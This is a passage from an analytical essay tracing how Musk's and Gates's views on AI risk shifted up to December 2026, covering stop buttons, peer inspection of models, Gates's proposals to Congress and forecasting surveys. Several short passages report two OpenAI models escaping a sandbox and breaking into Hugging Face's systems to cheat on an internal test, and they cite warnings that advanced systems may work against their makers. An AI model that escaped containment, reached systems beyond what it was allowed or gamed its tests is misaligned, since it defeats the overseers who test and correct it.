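She asked whether he had changed his view. He said the risk was "not zero", but that he had decided to look on the bright side because he could see no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots. He added that if a stop button existed, "we probably shouldn't press it", since he thought abundance for everyone was the likeliest result.

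That reason is not good enough by itself, because the most likely outcome is only one of the possible ones. Let $p$ be the chance of extinction, $B$ how much better than the present abundance would be, and $L$ how much worse extinction would be. If those are the only two outcomes, going ahead is the better bet on average when

$$(1-p)\,B > p\,L, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{L}{B} < \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

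At 10%, extinction would have to be less than nine times as bad as abundance is good, and at 20%, less than four times. Many people would think that losing everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later is worse than that. Others might disagree, but Musk did not argue the point. The calculation also assumes that the button stops AI forever. If people could press it, spend some years on safety and then start again, roughly as the 2023 letter asked, they could reduce $p$ and keep most of $B$.

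Musk hedged the remark with "at times" and "perhaps", so it may have been a passing thought. Later in the interview, he said he could go from exhilarated to terrified about AI in a single day.

When Minton Beddoes asked whether he still believed in a 10 to 20% chance of disaster, Musk avoided the number. He said that "in the long run, we're all dead", and talked about the distant time when the universe will have cooled. She objected that ten years is not very long, and asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had that chance of blowing up. "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it," he said. It isn't clear whether the "yes" meant that he would board or only that he took her point. A site that transcribed The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a shorter version of the conversation, added a summary in which Musk still holds to 10 to 20%, but he never confirmed the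 figure in the conversation.

### Rivals as inspectors

Shortly before the interview, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested a regulator that government and industry would share. Musk had talked to him for several hours, and in the interview he recommended steps that companies could take immediately. The heads of the leading laboratories would hold a call every week or every few weeks to discuss safety and security. Before any of them released a model much more capable than the existing ones, its competitors would get a week or two to test it over an online connection, so the company would not have to hand over a copy.

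If the competitors found something dangerous, they would tell the maker. If the maker did nothing, they would tell the government, which could limit the release. Musk wanted Chinese companies to take part too, with the Chinese government in the same role. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, described the government's role as a last resort. Musk still wanted governments to have some power over AI, as he had in 2014, but he now doubted that officials who were not building such models could tell which were dangerous.

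This is a reasonable point about expertise, and the incentives might work as he hoped, since a company would have a reason to look hard for faults in a rival's product. But it would also have a reason to exaggerate them, because it would profit from the rival's delay. If all the companies were in a hurry, they might go easy on each other. Musk's model was the American film industry, which rates its own films by their suitability for children. But a mistaken rating does little damage, and the industry can change it later.

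He also cited Amazon's recent warning to the White House that Anthropic's model Mythos could be used in cyberattacks. The warning supports his claim that companies spot dangers before officials do. It is a less convincing example of rivals keeping each other honest, because Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors.

A larger problem emerged within days, after Musk recorded the interview but before it came out. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment with no direct internet access, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal test. Outside review before release would not have prevented this, because the models did it while OpenAI was testing them itself. If Musk was right in 2015 that a machine might become uncontrollable at about the moment it reached human level, the danger could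 easily begin before anyone considered releasing it.

As Quiroz-Gutierrez noted, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already shared information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum. They did not show each other unreleased models, so Musk's plan would have gone further. But xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX, was not a member.

### From "Dario is right" to "Welcome to the Singularity"

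Two months after saying that nobody could stop AI, Musk supported a call to slow it down. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to improve their models more slowly. The essay came days after an AI researcher resigned from Anthropic in protest, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei. So did Musk, whose whole response was "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*).

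Musk's three words commit him to little, since he did not say how far xAI would slow down or under what conditions. But they suggest that he had not settled into simply enjoying the ride, as he had put it in July.

In October Musk returned to one of his oldest warnings, a tweet hoping that humans would not turn out to be a biological boot loader, which Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* dates to 3 August 2014. He still mentioned the risks, but he now suggested that humanity might count it as a success to have started a superintelligence that spread beyond Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

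Musk's long conversation with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, came out on 20 October but was recorded on 6 August, before Amodei's essay. Musk used the chimpanzee comparison again. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he imagined digital intelligence a million times greater than all biological intelligence and could not see how people would control it. He also offered some comfort, saying that people do not usually go into the forest to boss chimpanzees about, so a superintelligence might have little interest in ruling people.

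That is little comfort, since chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests for other uses. Hardly anyone who cuts down a forest hates the chimpanzees or wants to rule them. The same is true of the machine in Musk's own 2014 example, which was told to get rid of spam.

His answer was that a curious machine would find humanity interesting and want it to continue. He also thought that developers should not force a model to believe contradictory things. 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a loosely edited Chinese version of the interview, includes his example of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the crew to their destination but also to hide the mission's purpose from them, and it resolves the conflict by killing them. Avoiding contradictory orders is sensible, but a machine with consistent goals could still have bad ones.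 Curiosity is a doubtful safeguard too, since scientists are curious about mice and sometimes harm them in experiments.

On 22 November Musk announced on X that the event he had warned about had happened. "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," he wrote, and added, "Welcome to the Singularity." The singularity is a supposed point beyond which machines improve too fast for people to predict or control what follows. *Welcome to the Singularity* (Young, 2026) reported that Musk was replying to Liv Boeree, a former poker champion who comments on AI. That weekend an Anthropic employee had announced that he had used the company's model Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

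It is hard to know how much Musk meant by it, because he had changed his vocabulary. In late September President Trump ordered that artificial intelligence be renamed "Super Intelligence", and Musk adopted the term within days. "No more AI," he wrote (Pearl, 2026, *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'*), and he promised to rename one of his companies to match. On the same Sunday as the announcement, he wrote that SpaceX had not used AI for a landing but would use "a lot of SI in the future", where "SI" probably just means AI (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

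The word "unequivocal" suggests Musk meant the stronger sense, since nobody needs to announce that AI exists. But he also welcomed people to the singularity that day because of a safety improvement in Tesla's self-driving software, and he had already written "We are in the Singularity" in July. The announcement is better evidence of his mood than of a considered judgement that machines had passed a particular threshold, which in 2015 he would have expected to be an emergency.

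### How far he has changed his mind

Musk can be defended as consistent if he still sees the same risk but has given up on preventing it. Several of his statements support this. He told The Economist that he could not stop AI "even if I wanted to", and he told Isaacson much the same. According to Колиниченко's *Маск* (2026), a report for the Russian state broadcaster, he said that there is some chance of a threat to humanity's existence and that he can do nothing to stop it. On 19 October he wrote that "super persuasive super intelligences" might instantly overwhelm some people, possibly including him, according to EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026).

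Musk still holds most of his 2015 premises. He expects machines to become far more intelligent than people, and he is now surer that people will not control them. But he no longer assumes that anyone can change the balance between safety and progress, so on his current view no one could act on his earlier conclusion that safety should come first.

But this defence does not explain his answer about the stop button. Someone who had only lost hope of stopping AI would press the button if given one, and Musk said that people probably shouldn't. His new view of the boot loader is also a change in what he wants, or at least in what he can accept. He recommended Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machines run a rich civilisation, as the best picture of a future with AI. When Minton Beddoes then complained that people have little power in those books, Musk answered that they have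 some, "in their small way".

Musk has partly reversed himself. His estimate of the risk may be about the same, but he now avoids giving a number. He is much less confident that anyone can slow AI down, and he minds less than he used to if machines end up in charge. His support for Amodei seems at odds with this change. The simplest explanation is that he cannot stop AI by himself but might agree to a slower pace if his competitors did too.

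### Building what he warns against

Critics have long objected that Musk builds the technology he calls dangerous. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, found his explanation of why his company had to build powerful AI before others did "completely incomprehensible". A Chinese commentator, in 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, found it ironic that a man who feared an existential threat had helped speed it up.

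Musk replied to both Minton Beddoes and Isaacson that AI will come whether or not he works on it, so he can either watch or take part and try to influence the result. He told The Economist that "you can just sort of be sad about it" or "join the club".

Other builders make the same case. Isaacson started his interview series to ask them about the dangers, and in EconTalk's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026) he described them as feeling trapped in a race that none of them could pause. Each may be right about his own position, because a company that stops out of concern loses its influence while the others carry on. But when every company reasons this way, together they create the race that each treats as unavoidable. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, called it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable. In the posts that Giella reported,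 he agreed with Musk that people could hardly control a machine a thousand times smarter than themselves. He concluded that the industry should do something different, though Meta was in the race as well.

The reply also depends on Musk's participation making AI safer, and his own history gives little reason to expect that. He joined once before, with OpenAI, to improve the outcome, and by his own account the main effect was to speed everything up. The second attempt could turn out differently because he controls SpaceX, xAI's parent company, and can direct its work, which he could never do at OpenAI. A company with a strong model of its own also has a better claim to inspect other companies' models. But Musk could have volunteered xAI for the first inspection without waiting for anyone's agreement. When Minton Beddoes asked whether he had proposed the inspection scheme to his rivals, he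 said that he had suggested it to Hassabis and supposed he would talk to Amodei about it too.

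## Gates's case for concern, and how it changed

Musk expected a hard takeoff, but the argument for one at Boao came from Gates. He thought the brain's general learning algorithm would surpass human ability almost as soon as it worked on a computer, because the hardware would not have the brain's limits and the algorithm could read the whole internet.

### Facts and assumptions in the argument

His facts about human limits are hard to dispute. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 44 million words in a year and 3.5 billion in eighty years. Developers have trained language models on more than ten trillion words, or nearly three thousand such lifetimes of reading.

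The steps from there to a sudden superintelligence are assumptions. Gates supposed that human ability comes mainly from one learning procedure, and that engineers could separate it from the human body and upbringing. Children learn by picking things up, falling over and having adults correct them, and in 2015 nobody knew whether a machine could do without that experience. He also supposed that the internet held most of what a mind needs. But a lot of practical skill, such as how hard to grip a wet glass, has never been written down, and this may be one reason robots still lag behind software.

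Language models have since supported Gates's claim about reading better than his claim about the brain. They need thousands of lifetimes of text to become fluent, so they probably don't run the brain's algorithm. Ng had made the same point about translation software. The models' developers used a cruder method, gave them far more to read, and improved them in stages over several years. Gates said on a GeekWire podcast in 2026 that ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had shocked him. "I did not expect that a statistical machine would essentially learn to read," he said.

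The argument also covers only why a machine might become superhuman quickly. Gates relied on Bostrom's book for why the machine would do harm. This may be how he could later become relaxed about the danger without retracting anything he had said about speed.

### The calmer years

In September 2017 Gates told *WSJ. Magazine* that the control problem that worried Musk was not imminent, and that he and Musk disagreed about this. He said people should not panic about the problem but should not ignore it either. Eighteen months earlier, the World Economic Forum had reported that the two men agreed. Gates's timetable had probably not changed much, since he had written on Reddit in 2015 that the serious danger was decades away, but he now gave that distance as a reason for calm.

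ChatGPT did not alarm Gates at first. In a March 2023 essay, about four months after ChatGPT's release, he accepted that a machine might one day decide that its interests differed from ours, but he thought the problem was no more urgent than before. He also opposed the pause that Musk supported that month. Bove (2023), in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research*, reported that Gates was "scared" of AI in the wrong hands, but Gates thought this was a reason for everyone else to keep going. "You definitely want the good guys to have strong AI," he told ABC News that year, in an interview that Good Morning America later recalled. He also said in 2023 that "there's no threat", a statement Mollman contrasted with Musk's warning.

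By July 2023 Gates was calling the risks manageable and comparing AI to cars, which are dangerous but usable because people made rules for them. The headline of Pringle (2023), *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*, quoted him as saying the outlook was "not as grim as some people think".

The car comparison is hard to reconcile with his argument at Boao. Governments introduced speed limits and seat belts after a great many crashes, each too small to threaten everyone. If a machine goes from below human level to far above it almost at once, there may be no small accidents to learn from. Gates never said he had given up on a fast takeoff, but his advice in 2023 made sense for someone who expected a slow one. It was also close to what Ng had been saying all along.

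Fortune (2024) reported that Gates had also dismissed fears of mass unemployment and looked forward to a three-day work week in which "machines can make all the food".

Gates raised his estimate of what AI could do well before he raised his estimate of its dangers. In January 2025 he told *Wired* that people who compared AI to electricity or tractors "don't get it". Ng had compared AI to electricity for years to show how useful it would be. In February, CNBC reported, Gates told the comedian Jimmy Fallon that within ten years humans would not be needed "for most things".

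Fortune (2026) printed Gates's annual letter, "Optimism with Footnotes", that January. He still expected "a new era of unprecedented progress" within a decade, but he told readers to use 2026 to prepare for the loss of jobs. According to GeekWire, he also said in the letter that he now thought a natural pandemic was a smaller risk than a non-government group using open-source AI to design a biological weapon.

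### The essay of August 2026

Seven months later, Gates's title was no longer optimistic. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, he announced on 26 August 2026 that a "turbulent AI era" had begun. He wrote nearly 6,000 words and gave a round of interviews to go with them. In one, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said he was speaking up because AI had improved much faster than he expected and because the industry had ignored its own warning signs.

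Gates thought people underestimated AI partly because it still made silly mistakes. In the abridged *Guest essay*, he recalled that not long ago the models could not solve a simple Sudoku or count the Rs in "strawberry". He wrote that researchers were quickly fixing this with models that check their own work.

The other reason was that people compared AI with earlier inventions. Americans took generations to move from farms to offices, and the new jobs needed human thought. Gates argued that AI is different because companies can adopt it quickly and it can do the thinking. The personal computer took over a clerk's typing but left the clerk with other tasks. If AI can do those tasks too, displaced workers have no obvious jobs to move into.

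This is a serious argument, and it puts Gates at odds with Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity and the internet. It is more convincing about thinking than about speed, because a company can buy an AI system in an afternoon but may need years to reorganise around it, and a hospital or a court may need longer. In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (Gates, 2026), a set of longer extracts, Gates answered that competition forces companies to adapt, because once one automates and cuts its prices, its rivals have to follow or lose their customers to start-ups.

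Gates named three main risks. People would lose jobs permanently, starting with entry-level and mid-level office work. Criminals and governments would use AI to do more harm. And AI companions would replace human relationships, especially for children. Gates wrote that he had few friends as a boy and learned to get on with people only through hard work and his mother's help. He doubted he would have made the effort with a companion that was always available and never got angry.

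In 2015 Gates expected job losses in twenty or thirty years and strong AI some time after that. In 2026 he thought these dangers were all arriving together. He still expected large benefits in medicine and farming, but complained that the benefits of AI were coming more slowly. He said in Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* that unless something changed, there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome".

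### The thresholds

For years, Gates told GeekWire, people in AI had named certain points at which the industry would stop and think before going further. He listed five:

- AI makes it easier to build a biological weapon.
- AI makes it easier to launch a cyberattack.
- People become emotionally dependent on machines.
- AI wipes out large numbers of jobs.
- People lose control of AI.

Gates thought the industry was now "crossing every single one of those thresholds". He told Axios that several of them were "flashing either yellow or red", which is a weaker claim, since yellow means a threshold has not quite been crossed.

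Gates was most definite about weapons and hacking. In late September, he said on *The Ezra Klein Show* that AI had crossed both thresholds early in the year. His reasons, as reported in *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026), were that models leading up to Anthropic's Mythos had found security flaws in code that people had been checking for more than twenty years, and that small groups with the latest AI tools could now design a new pathogen, which only nation states could do before.

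The evidence about code is better than the evidence about pathogens. Anyone can confirm a software flaw by exploiting it, and the same discovery helps both attackers and defenders. A pathogen's design is only part of a weapon, because someone must still make the pathogen, keep it alive and spread it, and AI may help much less with those steps. Gates's case can still hold if attacks are hard, because even a low rate of success would be alarming if AI has raised the number of groups that could attempt one from a handful to a few thousand.

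His evidence on jobs is weaker, because large job losses were still a forecast. He wrote in August that office work was "being hit modestly", with employment down among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI but not among their older colleagues. He told Klein in September that AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed. He may be right that large losses are coming, and he argued that waiting for proof would leave no time to act.

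In late September Gates also warned that AI could cause a billion deaths, the warning that most of the headlines quoted. *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"* (Scribner, 2026) previewed his appearance on NBC's *Meet the Press*, and *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that he did not think a kill switch or self-regulation would be enough. A kill switch would do little against a pathogen that somebody had already released.

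### Losing control

Gates changed his mind most clearly about losing control of AI, the danger that Bostrom had written about. He told GeekWire that he used to think of this as something to worry about "many years from now", and that he was no longer sure. On the podcast he said that "we're seeing lack of control" already.

Gates cited Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. On a podcast two weeks before the essay, Greenblatt had said that developers understand less of what happens inside their systems as those systems improve, and that sufficiently advanced ones might work against their makers. Gates was struck that such experts were unsure whether anyone could control the machines. "I mean, what kind of risk have we chosen to run here?" he asked.

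At Boao, Gates reasoned for himself from how brains and computers work. Now he was relying mostly on people who studied AI systems, which is sensible because such systems existed by 2026.

But Gates conflated two meanings of "lack of control." In July, two OpenAI models had escaped from their test environment and broken into another company's computers. That was a lack of control, but people could still investigate and change the models afterwards. Bostrom feared a machine that nobody could correct, and no incident so far has been of that kind. Failures like the one in July are evidence that the one Bostrom feared is possible, but they do not show how soon it might happen.

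Gates also gave control a surprisingly small place in the essay. He discussed it under the heading about people doing harm, where he added AIs in brackets with a "perhaps", rather than as one of the three main risks. He wrote that AI systems "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend" and that the power to harm people would eventually extend beyond humans. He sounded more worried in the interviews.

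### Slowing down

According to Axios, Gates wrote in the essay that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide. He did not expect to see one, because the economic and geopolitical pressure to go faster was too strong.

This is less of a reversal than it looks, because his objection in 2023 was that pausing the "good guys" would leave everybody else free to continue, and a plan that worked globally would meet that objection. He does now think a slower pace would be good in itself, which is new. "For as long as I can remember, I've wished innovation could happen faster," he wrote. "With AI, my feelings are more complicated." He told GeekWire that it felt "very unnatural" to think that innovation might do more harm than good.

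He also said that the people running AI companies privately agreed with him. By his account, anyone in the industry who admitted the risks was told to stop hurting its public relations while it was "trying to raise trillions of dollars". Nobody can check these conversations, and Gates could be hearing what people think he wants to hear. Still, he knows most of these people, and what they reportedly told him was against their commercial interest.

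According to Tech Brew, Gates told the news site Semafor that he was shocked to be "sort of the first one saying, 'This is crazy.'" He was far from the first, and he must have known that, because he had recommended Bostrom's book eleven years earlier.

### What Gates proposed

Gates's highest priority was new institutions. He argued that each country needs a body that can set priorities across issues such as jobs, safety, markets and children, because a labour ministry or competition regulator may understand only its own field. He also wanted an international organisation that would borrow from nuclear weapons inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. He thought this would take years and require some cooperation between the United States and China.

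Gates gave GeekWire an example of a rule such bodies could make. Governments would require monitoring of any model, free or commercial, that can design new molecules, and the rule would stop people from copying the model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. President Trump's order of June 2026 set up the existing American arrangement, in which the government asks companies to submit their strongest models for testing up to 30 days before release. The order forbids turning this into a licensing scheme. Gates said "the whole thing seems so empty to me" and asked what result would count as dangerous and what anyone would do about it.

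His second idea, which he called "Human Reserved", was to keep some work for people even when machines can do it, much as a country keeps land as a nature reserve when it could build there. The idea came partly from watching the carers who looked after his father, who had Alzheimer's disease. One reason to reserve a job is that a machine shouldn't do it, and Gates gave the example of a robot telling a patient that an illness is incurable. Another reason is economic, and here he pointed out that a 55-year-old who has always worked in construction can't simply switch to working in a care home and be expected to find it fulfilling. He had discussed with Claude how to raise the reserved share of work to 40%, with shorter days and earlier retirement to spread the work among more people.

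Third, he wanted to tax robots and AI tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for usage. Employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually deduct the cost of a robot straight away. Gates thought a tax would slow the replacement of workers "a little" and pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. He would exempt clearly beneficial uses, such as making medicine cheaper.

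### Objections to the proposals

The robot tax has been criticized the longest, because Gates first suggested it in 2017. Larry Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary, replied that year that he saw no good reason to single out robots, since airport check-in kiosks and word processors also let fewer people do more work and hardly anybody wants to tax those. He thought it better to let the economy grow and share out the gains. Gates answered in 2026 that his critics ignore the value of work to people and communities, and that a society growing rich from AI can afford some inefficiency.

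That deals with efficiency, but the tax might not save many jobs. In Gates's example, a robot that costs \$10 an hour replaces a worker paid \$20 an hour. The American employer's payroll tax of 7.65% raises the worker's cost to \$21.53. Taxing the robot at the same rate raises its cost to \$10.77, so the employer still buys it. The government would have to charge \$11.53 an hour, more than the robot itself costs, to make the two equal. A modest tax would raise money but change the decision only where people and machines cost nearly the same. The complaint about deductions is also weaker than it sounds, since employers can deduct wages too.

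Gates raised the main difficulties with Human Reserved himself. He did not know who would decide what to reserve, how to stop companies from using robots anyway, or what would happen to trade when one country lets robots make something and another doesn't. The case for it is probably strongest for jobs where people specifically want a human, as with his father's carers, but those jobs need the least protection because customers would pay for a person anyway.

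Oren Etzioni answered the essay in a GeekWire column whose headline credited Gates with "the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription". This was a large concession from Etzioni, who had dismissed the fear of machine intelligence in 2015.

Others saw no need for new institutions. CTV News expected resistance from many in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration, who blamed "doomer" attitudes for giving AI a bad name. Klein put a more careful version of this objection to Gates, which was that companies already have enough reason to be cautious because customers can sue them for a dangerous product. Klein attributed this view to Trump, Trump's adviser David Sacks and, to a degree, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia.

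Gates called relying on the industry to regulate itself "just insane." He pointed out that makers of drugs, aircraft and cars have to meet safety rules as well as face lawsuits. He could have added that the threat of a lawsuit works well against a faulty appliance but is a poor deterrent to a small chance of killing a great many people, because a lawsuit can take no more from a company than it is worth, and that would never cover the damage.

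### The letter to Congress

On 4 December 2026 Gates turned his ideas into seven steps for the first hundred days of the new Congress. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, he called the comparison of AI with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading". His language had hardened since the summer. In August he wrote that AI would soon be substantially better than people at "many tasks", which he changed to "most tasks" in December. He had described his feelings about speed as "more complicated", and now called them "different".

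The requests had also become more specific. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, listed the main ones. Companies would have to share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models, and regulators could enforce restrictions. Congress would set standards for children's AI companions, change the tax laws to favour human employment, and consider reserving jobs such as teaching for people. Gates turned to Washington because "only the federal government has the capacity to respond at the necessary scale", as Marsano (2026) quoted him in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*. He had not turned against the technology, since his first step was for lawmakers and their staff to use AI in their own work, according to Stan (2026) in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*.

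He also asked Congress to ban the release of sufficiently powerful models in any form that lets users remove the safeguards. In September he had told Klein that open-source models could stay free, provided they ran on platforms where governments could check them. Either rule would end open-source AI as Ng defends it, at least for the strongest models, because people could no longer download one and do what they liked with it. But Gates also complained to Klein that Anthropic's filters were so strict that people who asked about cancer got a weaker model.

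The day before the letter came out, Gates said he expected significant cyberattacks to make the news every week in the coming years, and hoped they would get the United States to "wake up". In 2015 he had warned that a machine might surpass people before anyone noticed, but by 2026 he expected some warning, at least of the dangers he talked about most.

### Where Gates and Musk differ now

Gates told GeekWire that all the AI leaders he knew were worried, "which is basically everybody but Elon". He seems to have meant that Musk was the one leader he didn't know well, not that Musk wasn't worried.

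Gates and Musk do disagree about which dangers come first. Gates worries first about how people will use AI and what it will do to their jobs and their children, and he has only recently come to see the loss of control as a nearer danger. That loss is Musk's first concern, and he expects it within about ten years. The end of paid work hardly troubles him, because he thinks robots will produce so much that money will stop mattering. Gates sounded rather similar when he looked forward to the three-day week.

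Musk told Ng in 2023 that the risk came from supercomputers costing billions of dollars, while Gates is most afraid of a small group using a model that anyone can download. A government that agreed with Musk would watch a few large companies, but Gates's concern would require it to watch users as well.

Gates wants elected governments to lead by setting binding rules, and he thinks the companies should not be deciding such questions. Musk wants the companies to test each other's models and call in the government only if one of them ignores a warning about its model.

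Their forecasts are harder to compare because the bad outcomes they describe differ. Musk thinks abundance is the most likely outcome, while Gates sees a very high chance that the harm will outweigh the good unless governments act. But Gates's bad outcome includes a world with too few jobs and too many cyberattacks, which humanity would survive. Musk's 10 to 20% was a chance of extinction. He could therefore be more hopeful than Gates about what will probably happen and still be describing a worse risk.

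Musk and Gates have nearly swapped positions on slowing AI down. In 2023 Musk signed the call for a pause and Gates opposed it. In the summer of 2026 both men thought nobody could stop AI, but Gates would have liked someone to slow it down, while Musk said that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it. In September Musk backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Gates wrote in his letter to Congress that he agreed with Amodei too.

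## How far off was superhuman AI?

In 2015 Ng said AI might turn evil hundreds of years from now, and Gates said it would be strong enough to worry about in a few decades. Musk expected trouble much sooner. More than eleven years have passed since Boao, which is long enough to check most of their predictions about timing.

### What researchers expected

Before his book came out, Bostrom and his colleague Müller surveyed other researchers about this. They sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 answered. It included a question about when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075 (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

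The sample leaned towards enthusiasts. As Walsh (2017) noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, the largest group was 72 people from a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 were among the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The most-cited authors gave 2050 as their median for a 50% chance, only ten years later than the whole group, so the skew made only a modest difference. About one respondent in six said the chance would never reach 90%.

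*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reports a larger survey, run in 2016. Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people, about a fifth, replied. Their definition was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, since unaided machines had to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061.

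They also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every human occupation, and the forecast probability did not reach 50% until 2138. The two answers ought to be close, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. The 77-year gap between answers to nearly the same question suggests that most respondents had no firm view of the date.

The forecast hardly moved for several years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a 2019 survey that put the 50% point at 2060. Those who had also answered in 2016 shifted from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. The 2022 survey gave 2060 again, and the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gave 2047. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, so the experts brought their forecast forward by thirteen years after the public could already see the progress.

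Etzioni ran another survey in 2016 because he doubted that Müller and Bostrom had asked the right people. He asked 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a senior group, when they thought superintelligence as Bostrom defined it would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, two-thirds chose more than 25 years, and a quarter chose never.

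Gates's estimate of a "few decades" was therefore ordinary in 2015. Ng's estimate of centuries was unusual but not absurd, since many of Etzioni's respondents answered "never".

### Scoring the three men

A fair way to score each man's predictions is to check whether the event he named had happened by the date he gave. If he gave no date, or the date hasn't come yet, the best test is whether he still stands by what he said.

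Musk gave the clearest dates, but they turned out to be wrong. In November 2014 he wrote on the website Edge, in a comment that soon disappeared, that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was in the five-year timeframe, "10 years at most". By November 2024 people had used AI for fraud and fake videos, but nothing had happened on the scale Musk seemed to mean. Two OpenAI models escaped from their test environment twenty months after the ten years ended, and engineers could still deal with it. Musk could say that he predicted only a risk, but he didn't say how large it was, so no outcome could contradict that prediction.

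In March 2024 Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year", and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. The first prediction had not come true by December 2025 under any reasonable meaning of "smarter". That autumn, AI failed at nearly all the freelance projects that researchers tried it on. By July 2026 he expected AI to pass the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years, which moved that date from 2029 to about 2031.

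Gates has a better record, partly because his predictions were more modest. In January 2015 he did not expect AI to displace workers dramatically within ten years, and it did not. In 2017 he said the control problem was not imminent, which was right if "imminent" means within about five years. But he underestimated the pace of progress. He had expected decades to pass before machine intelligence was strong enough to be a concern, and by his own account it took eleven years. In March 2023 he thought the problem was no more urgent than before, but he changed his mind less than three and a half years later.

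Ng's estimate that AI turning evil is "hundreds of years" away can't be proved wrong unless it happens sooner. But he now says human-level AI is decades away, and it is hard to see why he would expect centuries to pass between the two.

Musk's predictions of superhuman AI have been too early every time, while Gates and Ng have both had to move theirs earlier. Gates's 2015 forecast still looks the most accurate of the three, although he later persuaded himself not to worry about superhuman AI.

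### Three measurements from 2025 and 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task a model can finish. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and find out or estimate how long each would take a skilled person. They then let the model try them and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple version, if $t$ is the time a person needs and $h$ is the model's "time horizon", the chance of success is

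$$P=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer. When $t=h$ the chance is exactly 50%, so the horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons had reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, and were doubling about every 3.6 months. The later figure comes from new, harder tasks, which METR needed because most of the old ones took people eight hours or less, as its *February 2026 progress report* explained. A 27-hour horizon would have surprised most people in 2015, but early in 2026 one forecaster guessed 24 hours by the end of December, with a likely range of 15 to 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities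 again*, the forecaster recalled that the trend since 2019 had pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and that the guess was higher in case progress was speeding up.

An AI with a horizon of 27 hours might not be reliable enough to be given three days of work. An employer might want it to succeed four times in five, and if $\beta$ is 1, the formula gives that success rate for tasks of a little under seven hours, a quarter of the horizon.

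The measurement is also rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of that size would put the 27-hour estimate anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in the older results, two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early progress look more impressive than it was, but it has little effect on the rise since March 2025, because that began at about an hour.

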